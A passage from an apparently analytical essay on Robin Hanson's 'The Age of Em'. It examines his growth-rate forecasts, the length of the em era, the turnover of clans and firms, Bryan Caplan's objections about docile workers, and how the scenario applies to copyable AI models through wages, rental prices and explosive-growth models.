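| Industry | 6.3 years in the model, about 15 in practice | More than 9.2 so far |

Each period grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson applied the speed-ups between earlier periods, including the one from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human foragers, to the modelled industrial growth rate. This gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which speed-up is used.

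These figures look more precise than they are. They start from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has not reached, because the model treats the industrial transition as only half complete in 2020. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, which matches the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%) but gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. When he refitted both models using only data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century and his preferred model predicted 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold.

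IEEE Spectrum carried a simpler version of the argument, in which past transitions sped up growth by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson concluded that the economy would double in "a week to a month", but dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era with a doubling time of days in the abstract of a later version of the 1998 paper.

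The two arguments support each other more than this uncertainty suggests, because Hanson also offers an explanation of what limited growth in each era. *Brain emulation economies* argues that foragers could easily have had more children but struggled to find more food. Farmers could add people and tools, but good land was scarce. Industry has enough land and can build machines quickly, but it cannot produce skilled workers as quickly. Ems would remove that shortage. The factory argument therefore gives a cause for the next jump in growth, while past jumps suggest how large it might be.

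### Objections to the forecast

Human history contains only two such transitions, to farming and to industry, and the sample gets larger only if one counts things like the growth of animal brains. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 essay, argues that there is also no rule for when the pattern applies. Nobody would use the history of economic eras to predict the effects of a 100-megaton bomb on New York, but we know the pattern doesn't apply there only because we have worked out what a bomb does. The essay suggests that the same kind of causal reasoning should settle the matter for AI. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered "no other basis for estimating such rates". In 2008 he had said that it would be foolish to ignore past patterns or to expect every one of them to continue.

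Hanson's reply is fair as far as it goes, since a rough estimate from two cases is better than none. But the same data also fit a different pattern. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled world output as accelerating smoothly, with random shocks, instead of moving through separate eras. In the simplest version, without the shocks, the growth rate is

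growth rate = s × y^B

where y is the size of the economy and s is a constant. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46% and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and the model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman does not believe this literally. He notes that it conflicts with the laws of physics, and he reads it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

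Whether growth accelerates smoothly or comes in separate modes may not matter much for the chance of very fast growth. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, considers separate modes as the main alternative to smooth acceleration, and its best guess is that explosive growth this century would still have a good chance under them. But the pattern matters a great deal for how long the em era would last. If growth accelerates smoothly, there are no eras with a typical number of doublings, and Hanson's estimate of a year or two loses its historical basis. Separate modes do fit the recent past better. Roodman acknowledges that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a nearly constant rate for 200 years, which his smooth-acceleration model does not explain well.

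Caplan rejects the whole forecast. He wrote on Econlib that the world economy will never double in a year, "much less monthly", because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks, such as zoning law. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both transitions, but people eventually overcame them. The first city or nation to overcome such obstacles might quickly dominate the world, so there is a strong incentive to try.

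Caplan answered, also on Econlib, that monthly doubling requires people to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He put the chance that ems would cause it at one in a million, which he called generous, and accused Hanson of applying growth theory to a situation it was never meant for. According to Hanson's summary in *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Past transitions show that bottlenecks can be overcome, but people had centuries to reform the institutions of a farming society, while an economy that doubles monthly would need comparable reforms within months.

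Part of this dispute is about physical production. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, from a 2026 series of posts, estimates how fast it could grow. The estimate uses US government tables of what 398 industries buy from one another, together with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. It assumes that robots and AI do all the work, production methods stay the same, and owners reinvest all output. Under these assumptions, the economy doubles in about a year. If some output goes to consumption, it doubles in about two years.

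Mining poorer ores hardly changes the result. Oil is a bigger problem, since building the capital for only two doublings would use up most of what is left, and an economy that switched to solar or nuclear power would grow more slowly. It would also take several years to shift today's economy from services and consumer goods to the heavy industry that the fastest growth requires. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives a similar initial doubling time of about a year, but suggests that it might eventually fall to days or weeks if technology keeps improving.

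*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* lets producers choose methods suited to very cheap labour, such as cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and to workplaces with no offices or driver's cabs. The doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Going much lower is hard because of the time that passes between making equipment and putting it to use. If capital produces a times its own value each year, and new capital takes T years to come into service, then the growth rate g satisfies

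g = a × e^(−gT)

Suppose capital reproduces its own value every month, so that a is 12. The economy doubles in three weeks with no delay and in about two months with a three-month delay. With that delay, making the capital twice as productive shortens the doubling time only to about six weeks.

Hanson's figure of weeks to a month therefore depends on production technology that does not yet exist and on much shorter building times. If machines can do every job, the physical evidence also counts against Caplan's view that output could never double in a year. This evidence has no bearing on his point about politics, because the fastest cases in Part 3 assume that planning and regulation take no time.

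### How long the era would last

Hanson bases his estimate of a year or two mainly on the historical pattern. Earlier eras lasted roughly seven to ten doublings of output, or 16 if one counts the growth of animal brains. At one doubling a month, that is seven to 16 months. If output instead doubles once a year, the em era would by the same reasoning last seven to 16 calendar years, or at least 7,000 subjective years for kilo-ems.

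Some people objected that ordinary AI would follow the first ems within hours, ending the em era almost as soon as it began. In reply, Hanson cited AI researchers he had asked how far their own subfields had come toward human ability in 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. An economy that doubles every 15 years doubles 20 times in three centuries.

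Hanson then assumed that AI advances in step with innovation in the rest of the economy. Faster growth would bring human-level AI sooner, but it would not change how many doublings of the economy away it is. If ems arrived when AI was halfway there, ten doublings would remain, which would take ten months at one a month. Copying ems also increases output without innovation, so if half of all growth came from copying, the ten doublings would become 20. Ems might speed up AI research by studying their own circuits, but he doubted that this would even double its pace. If it did, at least five doublings would still remain, or about 415 subjective years for a kilo-em.

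A more ambitious version of the objection involves a million copies of the best AI researchers, each running at a million times human speed. Hanson replied that each copy would cost at least a million times as much to run as a human-speed em, so the team would cost at least as much as a trillion ordinary ems, and the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford it. Adding researchers also brings diminishing returns, and in some fields progress seems to rise only with the square root of their number. And if this approach worked for AI, it would work in most other fields too, so AI would improve only a little faster than the rest of the economy.

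These replies give good reason to doubt that research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. But the figure of ten doublings, unlike the growth forecast, depends on the belief that AI would take centuries to reach human level at its old pace. Hanson still held that belief in 2016, and events since then have made it outdated.

### Where growth has to stop

No economy can keep doubling every month for long. The world uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. If each unit of output always took the same amount of energy, the economy would use all the Sun's power after about 44 doublings. That would take less than four years at one doubling a month, or about 660 years at the 15-year doubling time of recent decades.

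An economy confined to the Earth would reach its limit much earlier. After 13 doublings, it would use as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the planet. *Brain emulation economies* says ems would have "enormous room to grow" before raw materials and land ran short. A factor of several thousand is enormous, but an economy that doubled every month would grow that much in 13 months. An em era of two years would therefore need power from space or much less energy per unit of output.

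Better efficiency delays these limits without removing them. Hanson expects em hardware to need much less energy than a human brain for the same thinking, but every tenfold improvement allows only 3.3 more doublings, and even a millionfold improvement allows only 20. Relying on goods that take almost no energy would not remove the limits either. *The future of growth* quotes a calculation by Hanson that doubling every 15 years for ten thousand years would multiply output by 10^200, while our galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms. An economy that doubled every month would reach the same multiple in 56 years.

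Expanding into space would seem very slow to fast minds. A seven-month trip to Mars would last more than 580 subjective years for a kilo-em. Light from the Sun takes nearly six subjective days to reach the Earth, so kilo-ems scattered around the solar system could exchange messages but not hold a conversation. An economy that used most of the Sun's power would have to spread far beyond a single compact city.

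Growth would therefore have to slow within a few years or decades of reaching Hanson's pace. In his 1998 paper on growth modes, Hanson thought the economy would very likely reach fundamental limits within a few decades of the next transition. Em history would continue after growth slowed. If the doubling time went back to 15 years, a kilo-em would live through 15,000 subjective years between doublings.

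Rivalry could also continue without growth, because firms and clans can still take customers and hardware from one another. World output grew by less than 0.1% a year during the farming era, yet empires and dynasties still rose and fell.

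## What turns over and what persists among copies, clans and firms

Competition in an emulation economy would replace some things far faster than others. In Hanson's scenario most individual ems last less than a day, while machines and buildings last months. Clans mostly keep their positions, so an employer could replace its whole workforce every morning with new copies of the same few people. The values common among ems shift a great deal at the start and probably much less afterwards.

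### Copies that last a day, or a few centuries

At any one time most ems are spurs, according to the *Introduction* and opening chapters of *The Age of Em*. An em splits off a spur at the start of the workday, and the spur ends, or retires to a much slower speed, when the job is done. Many of these jobs take about a subjective hour. If the contract lawyer has to find one clause in a 600-page agreement, she can make a spur to read it. The spur sends back the page number and ends, and the lawyer has no memory of reading the agreement.

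Hanson estimates that spurs cut the cost of a task by a factor of two or three. Most of the saving probably comes from not paying for rest. An em who keeps her memories needs sleep and time off, and her hardware costs money during both. If she works 70 hours of a 168-hour week, each hour of work requires 2.4 hours of running time. A spur starts rested and stops before she tires, so the employer pays only for the work. But nobody learns anything from the task, so spurs are a poor choice for work that teaches the worker about her customers or tools.

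Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as a question of whether they wanted to remember the afternoon, rather than as a death. Spurs also let ems share secrets in a limited way. Two negotiating ems can each put a spur into a "safe", a sealed computer that outputs only a yes or a no. Inside, one spur shows the other her confidential records. The other em then learns only whether she would agree if she knew what they contain.

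Ems who last longer than a day mostly belong to teams. When a job has a large market, a firm copies a whole team that already works well. Its members start together, socialise mainly with one another, and almost never split up before they end or retire together. In specialised jobs, colleagues come and go at different times. If a team member becomes depressed or lovesick, the firm may go back to a version saved before the trouble began instead of trying to cure her. Hanson calculates that ems could afford to save a version at least every five subjective minutes.

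Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible with experience, so even the longest-lasting ems would eventually have to stop work. After a few subjective centuries at most, he thinks, an em could no longer compete with younger ones. He sees this as a case of a general rule that systems that adapt to one context become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He defends the rule in *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and finds the same tendency in animal brains, product designs, species and single cells. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire offered open-source software that runs the internet, such as the Apache web server, as a counterexample. No human has lived much past 120, so nobody knows when an em's mind would become too inflexible. In his 1994 essay, Hanson put the limit at "a few hundred or thousand years".

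A kilo-em who works for 200 subjective years finishes her career in about two and a half months of calendar time, so an em era of two years has room for ten such careers in succession. One clan can hold the same job through all ten, because the employer can restart the same person each time from a copy saved at her best age.

A retired em can live on cheaply at a much slower speed for as long as em civilisation lasts, though a collapse or revolution could kill her.

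### Short-lived equipment and larger firms

Fast growth makes durable equipment a bad investment. Suppose the economy doubles every month and the interest rate is 100% a month to match. A dollar received a year from now is then worth about a fortieth of a cent today. A building that lasted forever would be worth only 1.6% more than one that provided the same service but fell down after six months. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the permanent building would be worth about 40 times as much.

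Hanson therefore expects ems to make capital goods that wear out sooner and more single-use products. They would put up buildings quickly from standard modules and not expect them to last long. He also expects the em economy to get rid of weak firms and practices faster than ours does. Good em firms could expand by copying a whole team, with its habits and working relationships, and opening a hundred branches as good as the original. A company today cannot clone an excellent department, and its tenth branch is often worse than its first.

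Despite this turnover, Hanson predicts larger firms with higher market shares. Managers can coordinate more people if they run faster than their staff. Clans would buy into the firms that employ them, which would give their members a reason to be useful to the firm instead of gaming its evaluations. Hanson also expects lower markups, although higher market shares often let firms charge more, because em firms would focus more on cost than on novelty and clans would buy in bulk for their members.

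The forecast is about how large the leading firms would be, and a large firm can still lose its place. A challenger with a better team can copy that team as easily as the incumbent can copy its own. The incumbent's best defence may be to buy the challenger, and Hanson thinks em law and finance would support hostile takeovers more than ours do.

This turnover is fast in calendar time but slow in the subjective time of fast ems. A firm that a rival puts out of business after six months has lasted 500 subjective years for its kilo-em employees, longer than almost any company today has existed. A machine that wears out in six months has lasted through several of their careers. Methods would also change less with each doubling of output than they do now, because more of the growth would come from adding workers and less from innovation. The *Introduction* therefore describes the em world as more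 stable than ours from its inhabitants' point of view.

### Why the same clans stay on top

Most wages in the em economy would go to about 1,000 clans, each made up of copies of one of the people best suited to em jobs. Everyone would know each clan by a single name, such as "John". Ems would deal with copies of the same few people all their lives and learn how far to trust them. They would discriminate against less common clans, so large clans would have an advantage simply because of their size.

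Hanson goes further in a post about inequality on Overcoming Bias, where he expects a few clans to dominate each occupation as a few brands dominate most product categories. He describes such markets with a power law, in which the number of brands larger than some size x is proportional to

x^(−a)

If a is 1, doubling the size halves the number of brands, so large and small brands hold equal amounts in total. If a is ½, doubling the size cuts the number by only 29%, and the largest brands hold most of the market. Hanson cites data on American food and sporting-goods brands, where a was below 1 in 83% of the 48 categories with a reliable estimate. The largest share held by any brand was 75%. He guesses that no clan, firm, city or nation in the em world would hold more than a third of its respective total, which he considers compatible with vigorous competition. The brand data support the idea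 of a few large clans in each trade, but not a ceiling of a third in particular.

Hanson's 1994 essay suggests that the first people scanned might keep their lead for good if scanning a new person costs far more than copying an existing em, or if hardware is so cheap that the earliest ems run very fast from the beginning. In either case, by the time anyone else was scanned, the early ems would have more experience and lower costs, and employers would already know what they could do. Copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might then fill almost every kind of job. Hanson argued against delaying scanning because computers get cheaper with time, so if politicians held it back for twenty years, the first ems afterwards would have an even bigger advantage.

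Early clans would be at a disadvantage because their members start out older. Hanson expects the first scans, which destroy the brain, to be of people at the peak of their careers, and no saved copy can be younger than the person was when scanned. Later scans would be of young people, who learn better, and their clans could overtake the early ones in jobs that are new or have changed a lot.

*Variations* predicts that random drift in each clan's capital, new tweaks to em minds and better knowledge of which clans suit which jobs will all slowly increase the top clans' share of jobs and wealth, even though luck and tweaks might be expected to unsettle the ranking.

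A simple calculation shows how luck alone can concentrate wealth. If 1,000 clans start with equal wealth, any ten of them hold 1% of the total. If each clan's wealth then rises or falls at random by about 10% relative to the average each time the economy doubles, the richest ten hold about 3% after 24 doublings and about 9% after 100.

Drift of this kind changes which clans are richest when they are nearly equal, but it hardly ever lets a poorer clan overtake one that is far ahead. If one clan starts with ten times the wealth of another, the poorer clan has about a one in 2,000 chance of having overtaken it after 24 doublings. Larger shocks would change the ranking more, as would a tweak that worked only on one clan's brains. But according to *Variations*, new tweaks would probably come slowly after an early burst of discoveries, and they might add little value.

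### Which values would spread

Hanson argued in 1994 that selection would favour ems whose values give their line of copies the highest long-run return on investment. Investment includes spending on new copies, on training, and on leisure as far as it makes an em work better. An em who is too reluctant to copy herself leaves few successors and little wealth. An em who copies herself just because she likes having copies around becomes numerous for a while, but her copies are poor and her line later falls behind. Selection would therefore not make ems as poor as possible.

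Attitudes to a copy's ending would also change. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 to launch in a new business, has a 10% chance of earning $20,000, and otherwise runs out of money and loses her hardware. On average, the venture returns twice its cost. An em who dreads such a death turns it down. Another em compares it to forgetting a party because she was drunk, since she loses only what has happened since the copy was made. If she launches a hundred copies, about ten succeed and her clan roughly doubles its money.

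Selection would still work against clans that risk all their wealth. A bet that triples a clan's entire wealth 60% of the time and otherwise destroys it has a high average return, but a clan that takes it ten times in a row has a 99.4% chance of ruin. Hanson suggests in a footnote that evolved values would be close to risk-neutral over the long term, which implies caution about large bets in any one period. The ems who came to dominate would readily risk single copies but would hardly ever risk the clan's whole wealth.

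The wish to have children might be the hardest value to change, because it is so deeply ingrained. Having children would also be expensive. Children offer new perspectives, but adult ems can too, at much lower cost.

Copying passes on values far more reliably than upbringing does. This helps successful values spread but leaves less variation for selection to act on. Hanson thought there would be enough variety anyway. Identical twins raised together differ more than those raised apart, he wrote, and a member of a clan of a million might likewise try hard to be different. Experimenters could also rerun a mind from the same starting point, using drugs or even torture, until they found the attitudes they wanted. He did not advocate this and suspected it would be unnecessary, but he thought someone would try it if it worked.

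By the time he wrote *The Age of Em*, Hanson also expected ems to value work, order, hierarchy and religion more, as farming societies did. He links this shift mainly to poverty, since richer nations today tend to be more individualistic and tolerant, so it could happen without selection. Caplan objected on Econlib that income and conservatism hardly correlate, because richer people are more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones. Hanson answered that he had been comparing nations and had explained what he meant by conservatism.

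### How much selection fits into a short era

How far any of these values spread depends on how many times the population doubles. Take a clan with 0.1% of the em population, and suppose that each time the rest doubles, the clan grows 5% more, so that it multiplies by 2.1. The ratio of clan members to everyone else starts at 1 to 999 and rises by 5% with every doubling. After n doublings it is

1.05^n / 999

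The clan makes up half the population when this ratio reaches 1, which takes about 142 doublings. To reach half in 20 doublings, it would need an advantage of about 41%. The last column of the table shows its share after 24 doublings, which is a two-year era at one doubling a month.

| Extra growth per doubling | Doublings needed to reach half | Share after 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 234 | 0.2% |
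| 5% | 142 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 73 | 1% |
| 41% | 20 | 80% |
| 100% | 10 | Nearly everyone |

An advantage of a few per cent therefore makes almost no difference in a short era. In Hanson's 1998 model, the number of machine workers doubles nearly twice as often as output, so the clan with a 5% advantage would make up about 0.8% of the population by the time output had doubled 24 times. Energy limits would probably end growth long before a 142nd doubling. Selection could continue after growth ends, but that would be outside the em era Hanson describes.

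One leading clan seems unlikely to have a 41% advantage over another. In Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimates from the spread of today's wages that the best worker in the world at a task is four or five times as productive as the median person, but only about 3% more productive than the second best and 5% more than the third. If a clan pays for its growth out of its own earnings, a 3% lead in productivity adds at most a few per cent to its growth at each doubling. The clan might not use the lead for growth. Hanson calculates that the best clan could instead take an extra 20 minutes of leisure a day and still compete.

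Outside investors could make selection much faster. Half of all hardware is new after each doubling, and investors decide who runs on it. If they gave 60% of the new hardware to the same clan, its share of the population would rise from 0.1% to more than half in three doublings. They might do so early on, when the choice is between an ordinary lawyer and one who is four times as good, or between someone who refuses low wages and someone who accepts them. They would have much less reason later, once every candidate was excellent and willing to work for low wages.

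Most selection would therefore happen at the start, in the choice of whom to scan and whom to fund. In 1994 Hanson similarly expected the values of a few early ems with extreme attitudes to become dominant soon. After that, he thought, values could change only as fast as individual minds drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. If the era lasts a year or two, the people who make the first choices have far more influence on its values than the competition that follows.

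### Would employers choose docile people?

Caplan agrees with Hanson that employers would be very selective, but he expects them to choose a different kind of person than Hanson does. Hanson predicts how ems would behave by analogy with humans, yet he also expects firms to copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of them. In his June 2016 review, Caplan asked why firms would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, he wrote, most of the detail in Hanson's book was roughly the opposite of what would happen.

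Caplan later explained why he thought most ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He expected that neither most people nor the law would see ems as human. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what situation the copies woke up in. They would act out of self-interest, and he thought the only selfish reason to treat workers better than slaves is not knowing how much they can do.

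Caplan illustrated the problem of information in a reply to Hanson. A slave owner who threatens to execute everyone who produces less than the 90th percentile has to kill 90% of his slaves. An owner of ems can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and demand the same from all the others. *Robin's Turing Test*, a post on Caplan's blog Bet On It, points out that docile ems would be cheaper still, because their owners would not have to spend anything on frightening them into obedience.

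Hanson accepts that ems might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today. In *Caplan on Age of Em* he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. He adds that modern employees accept more ranking and domination at work than most foragers or farmers would have. We still understand those people by analogy with ourselves, and he thinks we could understand ems the same way.

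*Caplan Debate Status* adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or murder victims. That is a good point about the first ems, but a volunteer's expectations do not protect her later copies unless the law or her clan can enforce them.

Hanson also read up on the economics of slavery and found no support there for Caplan's claim about ems. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) judged some statements in Hanson's summary to be wrong and others open to dispute.

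Caplan said on Econlib that if he was right about docility, at least 90% of Hanson's details were wrong. Hanson doubted that docility mattered so much and challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan drew pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. He published his comments in *Hanson's Predictions* on Bet On It and concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong".

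Several of his objections did not depend on ems being docile. He doubted that virtual meetings would produce larger cities, given how little telecommuting had done, and he saw no reason why computer viruses wouldn't trouble ems the way germs trouble us. Elsewhere he relied on docility, arguing that robot-like ems would not make excuses or worry about life events, and would not organise themselves into clans because they would belong to their owners' teams.

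In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson tallied Caplan's comments on 23 quotations. He excluded two that he thought Caplan had misread, one that was a quarrel about a word, and one that Caplan had said he could not judge. Caplan accepted seven of the remaining 19 and rejected 12, so by that count Hanson was wrong on 63% of them. Six of the rejections depended on ems being robot-like. Hanson wrote that without that premise, the figure would be 31%.

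The 31% figure holds only if Caplan would have accepted all six of those predictions had he thought ems were like ordinary people. If those six are left out, he rejected six of the remaining 13, or 46%. Neither figure measures the book's accuracy, because five pages are a small sample and both judges were parties to the argument. But the exercise shows that docility matters a great deal for Hanson's claims about identity and clans, and much less for his claims about firms.

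Hanson and Caplan agree that competition would select the most productive workers. Hanson concludes that the best evidence of what those workers would be like is the most productive people alive today. In his experience they are "not remotely" robot-like, and he asked Caplan to name any workers who were. Hanson had consulted dozens of articles on productivity for his book and had never come across the claim that robot-like workers, or tortured slaves, do best in modern jobs, and Caplan had cited nothing to support it.

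For jobs that need initiative, Hanson has the stronger evidence. But an owner wants the largest profit, which may not come from the most productive worker. A free em keeps everything she produces above her running costs. At the top of Hanson's wage estimate, which is four times the cost of hardware, an obedient em who produces half as much and receives only her hardware still earns her owner a profit equal to the hardware's cost. At subsistence wages that profit mostly disappears, and an obedient em is worth choosing only if she is also good at the job.

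The forecast of rapid turnover among firms holds either way. Caplan agreed that firms with better teams could copy them and quickly displace weaker rivals, and he thought robot-like workers would make it even easier to replace inefficient arrangements. But in his version humans hold all the wealth, so a clan of ems could not save, invest in its own copies or compete for a larger share of the economy. Only the human owners' fortunes would rise and fall. He also concluded, in Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, that ems selected in this way would differ only modestly from other kinds of AI.

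## AI models in place of brain emulations

If employers chose ems so docile that they hardly differed from other AI, as Caplan expects, much of the scenario might hold without any ems. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson lists facts that are true of "any sort of robot". A robot's mind is a computer file, so its owner can store it indefinitely, copy it, and send it around the world at the speed of light. He argues that copying alone would make wages fall to the cost of making another worker and could let the economy double every month. Many of his other predictions depend on workers having human minds, including those about friendship within teams, religion, and how a copy made for a short task feels about ending.

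### Would ems come first?

Hanson chose ems partly because they are easier to predict than other AI. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview from about ten years after the book, he explains that the range of possible AIs is enormous, whereas we already know a lot about human beings. He also expected ems to arrive first. At the pace AI researchers had described to him, human-level AI was centuries away, while he thought the technology for ems could be ready within roughly one century.

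He kept this view after language models became famous. Hanson's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 was in the news, put the median date for human-level AI at about 2150. He recalled that impressive demonstrations in 1983 had persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI research, and said that similar ones had appeared in every decade since 1950. He preferred to look at where income goes. Far more went to people than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI, whose share was tiny and rising very slowly. He guessed that ems were "a bit more likely" than systems based on language models to reach human level first.

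Early on, the blog Bayesian Investor called the slow arrival of other AI one of the most important assumptions in Hanson's book. It also reported a complaint by the blogger Scott Alexander that Hanson had passed over formal surveys of AI researchers in favour of informal ones that suited his views. Hanson replied that researchers can judge past progress in their own subfield better than they can forecast the future.

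After the book came out, Hanson argued that the order in which ems and AI arrived might not matter much. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that an old technology survives when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. Asphalt carries nearly all the traffic that gravel once did, but people still walk, wear wool and buy paper books. Mental work varies so much that he expected human minds to stay better at some of it for a long time. Humans might still lose quickly, because their brains are confined to biological hardware while computers keep improving. Ems would not have that handicap, since they would run on the same chips as AI, and Hanson thought they might even win back jobs that humans had lost. He also thought brains were better integrated than artificial software, which relies on separate modules and becomes outdated faster.

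This argument made him much more confident. In the book he had expected at least 5% of future situations to be "usefully informed" by his analysis, without assuming that ems come first. He now gave the book an 80% chance of being a useful guide, and said it would still be relevant if ems earned only 10% of the world's income.

The argument is weak by the standard of Hanson's own examples. He wrote that technologies which take over completely tend to have "some simple essential commonality", and he expected AI to lack one because it would be a collection of many specialised tools. The main alternative he considered, which he thought very unlikely, was that a single team would discover the secret of general intelligence. Language models fit neither description, because several competing companies use broadly the same method, and it handles law, programming, mathematics and translation. AI models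 therefore look more like asphalt than he expected. They also keep improving while ems remain unbuilt, and an em's software would be a fixed copy of a human brain.

By 2026 Hanson had come to fear that the em future would be "put off for longer than I had hoped", as he told Info-Tech, mainly because he expects our civilisation to decline first. He still saw a "substantial chance" that ems would be the first human-level AI, and said that a scenario with even a 1% chance deserves a book. He also presented the scenario at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico that year. In an undated post on Overcoming Bias, he writes of "broadly human-level AI, or ems" as alternatives that would serve the same purpose.

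The evidence is now strongly against ems coming first. AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, whereas brain researchers have yet to emulate a mouse. AI revenue, Hanson's preferred measure, has also started to rise, and "AI revenue explodes" is the first exhibit in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* That revenue is still a small fraction of what employers pay people. Even so, the em scenario's value now depends mostly on what it implies for copyable workers that are not emulations of human brains.

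### Who owns the worker, and who can change it

An em could own herself, save money and lend it to her copies, but an AI model cannot legally hold property. The developer or a cloud company rents it out and keeps whatever customers pay above the running costs. The clans that dominate Hanson's economy therefore have no direct counterpart among AI models, and shareholders do the saving and investing instead. Caplan thought ems would also work for their owners' profit, because people would refuse to see them as human, but for AI models this is already the normal business arrangement.

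Hanson's wage forecast assumed that a few able ems would accept very low pay. The forecast does not need this assumption for AI models, because a developer can start another thousand copies of a model without asking whether it wants to be copied. The forecast is therefore stronger for AI models than for ems.

Ems are also much harder to redesign than AI models. In his talk, Hanson treats an em as a black box that its operator can only switch on or off, copy, erase, and run faster or slower. Developers can retrain an AI model, shrink it, teach it a new skill or make it more obedient, although they cannot set its character exactly. Caplan complained on Econlib that Hanson's analysis tacitly assumes ems are "just as human as you or me". Nobody can assume that about AI models, so predictions based on fatigue, sleep, ageing or a taste for hierarchy are unsupported for them.

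The forecast of typical speeds is also less well supported for AI models, because it rests partly on fitting a career between two doublings of the economy, and AI models have no careers. Firms racing their rivals would still pay for speed.

Spurs, copies made for one task and then ended, are closer to how people already use AI models than to anything humans do. A user starts a copy for a task and closes it afterwards, without having to persuade it that ending is like forgetting a party rather than dying. The copy usually passes on only its output.

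AI models also get replaced much sooner than ems would. An employer could restart the same em from her best age for career after career, because nobody would know how to build a better version of her. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. That gives customers a strong reason to switch models, but those who do are still buying from OpenAI. Models can therefore be replaced quickly while the companies that make them stay mostly the same.

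This changes how values would spread. An em clan with a 5% advantage in growth would need about 142 doublings to go from a thousandth of the population to half, but a developer can give a new version different dispositions and put it into every customer's workplace within days. Competition for customers could lead to the change, but so could a decision by managers or a government order.

Finally, a few developers might supply nearly all the workers. Anyone with a talent could be scanned and start a new clan, and Hanson expected about a thousand clans to earn most wages. Training a leading AI model is far more expensive. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) put the cost of the best systems at hundreds of millions of dollars and expected it to pass a billion soon. One such model can work in hundreds of trades at once. Hanson guessed that no clan would hold more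 than a third of the em economy, and there is even less reason to expect such a limit for the copies of one AI model.

### From a wage to a rental price

An AI model receives no wage, but customers pay to use it. Competition among sellers pushes the price towards the cost of computing, much as competition pushes em wages towards subsistence. Training is an additional cost, and it adds more to each year of work when models are replaced sooner. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model that does the work of a million people for six months before a better one replaces it. Training then adds $2,000 to the cost of each year of work. If the same model does the work of ten million people, training adds only $200.

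Developers cannot all sell at computing cost for long, because none would earn back what it spent on training. Either some leave the market and the rest raise their prices, or the better models keep a temporary lead that customers will pay for. A seller can charge more than computing cost only while buyers lack a good substitute. Once a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that define a model) of an equally good model, any cloud company can run it and undercut the seller. Scarce chips could also keep prices up even with many developers, but most of the profit would then go to chipmakers. For work that people can also do, what an employer would have to pay a person caps the price.

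The human wage depends on where in this range the price settles. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into three groups according to their relation to AI. AI can replace some of them, such as customer service staff and routine coders. Others, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build it. Doctors, teachers and other workers do neither, but benefit from using it. In the equation for final output, replaceable labour and AI enter as a sum:

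Y = A × (S + X)^a × C^b × F^c

Here S is replaceable labour, X is the amount of AI in use, C and F are the other two kinds of labour, A is productivity, and a, b and c add up to one. Employers pay the same for a unit of S as for a unit of X because they treat the two as interchangeable. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls, and so does the pay of replaceable workers, even though total output rises. Pay for the third group rises at the same rate as output, and pay for those who build AI rises faster.

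A monopolist selling AI would charge more and sell less than competing firms would, so the pay of replaceable workers would fall less and fewer of them would have to change jobs, but output would be lower. Market power would thus protect some people from the fall in wages that Hanson forecasts, by making AI labour expensive for everyone. Jackson and Kanik find that the monopolist's profits would at first be too small for a tax on them to compensate the workers who lose, but that such a tax could compensate them later.

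Their model assumes that people remain necessary for building AI. If AI took over that work too, the people who do it, who are the best-paid group, would also become replaceable.

### Growth when investors can build workers

In recent growth models, investors can accumulate AI workers as they now accumulate factories. Korinek, like Hanson in 1998, counts machines that can replace people as part of labour in his production equation. Investors can increase both these machines and other capital, so no fixed input holds back growth. Pay rose about 20-fold in the industrial era because labour was scarce, but in this model people become no scarcer than machines.

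*Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), asks how fast such an economy would grow. They call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year. In their first model AI does research as well as production, and output is

Y = A K^β

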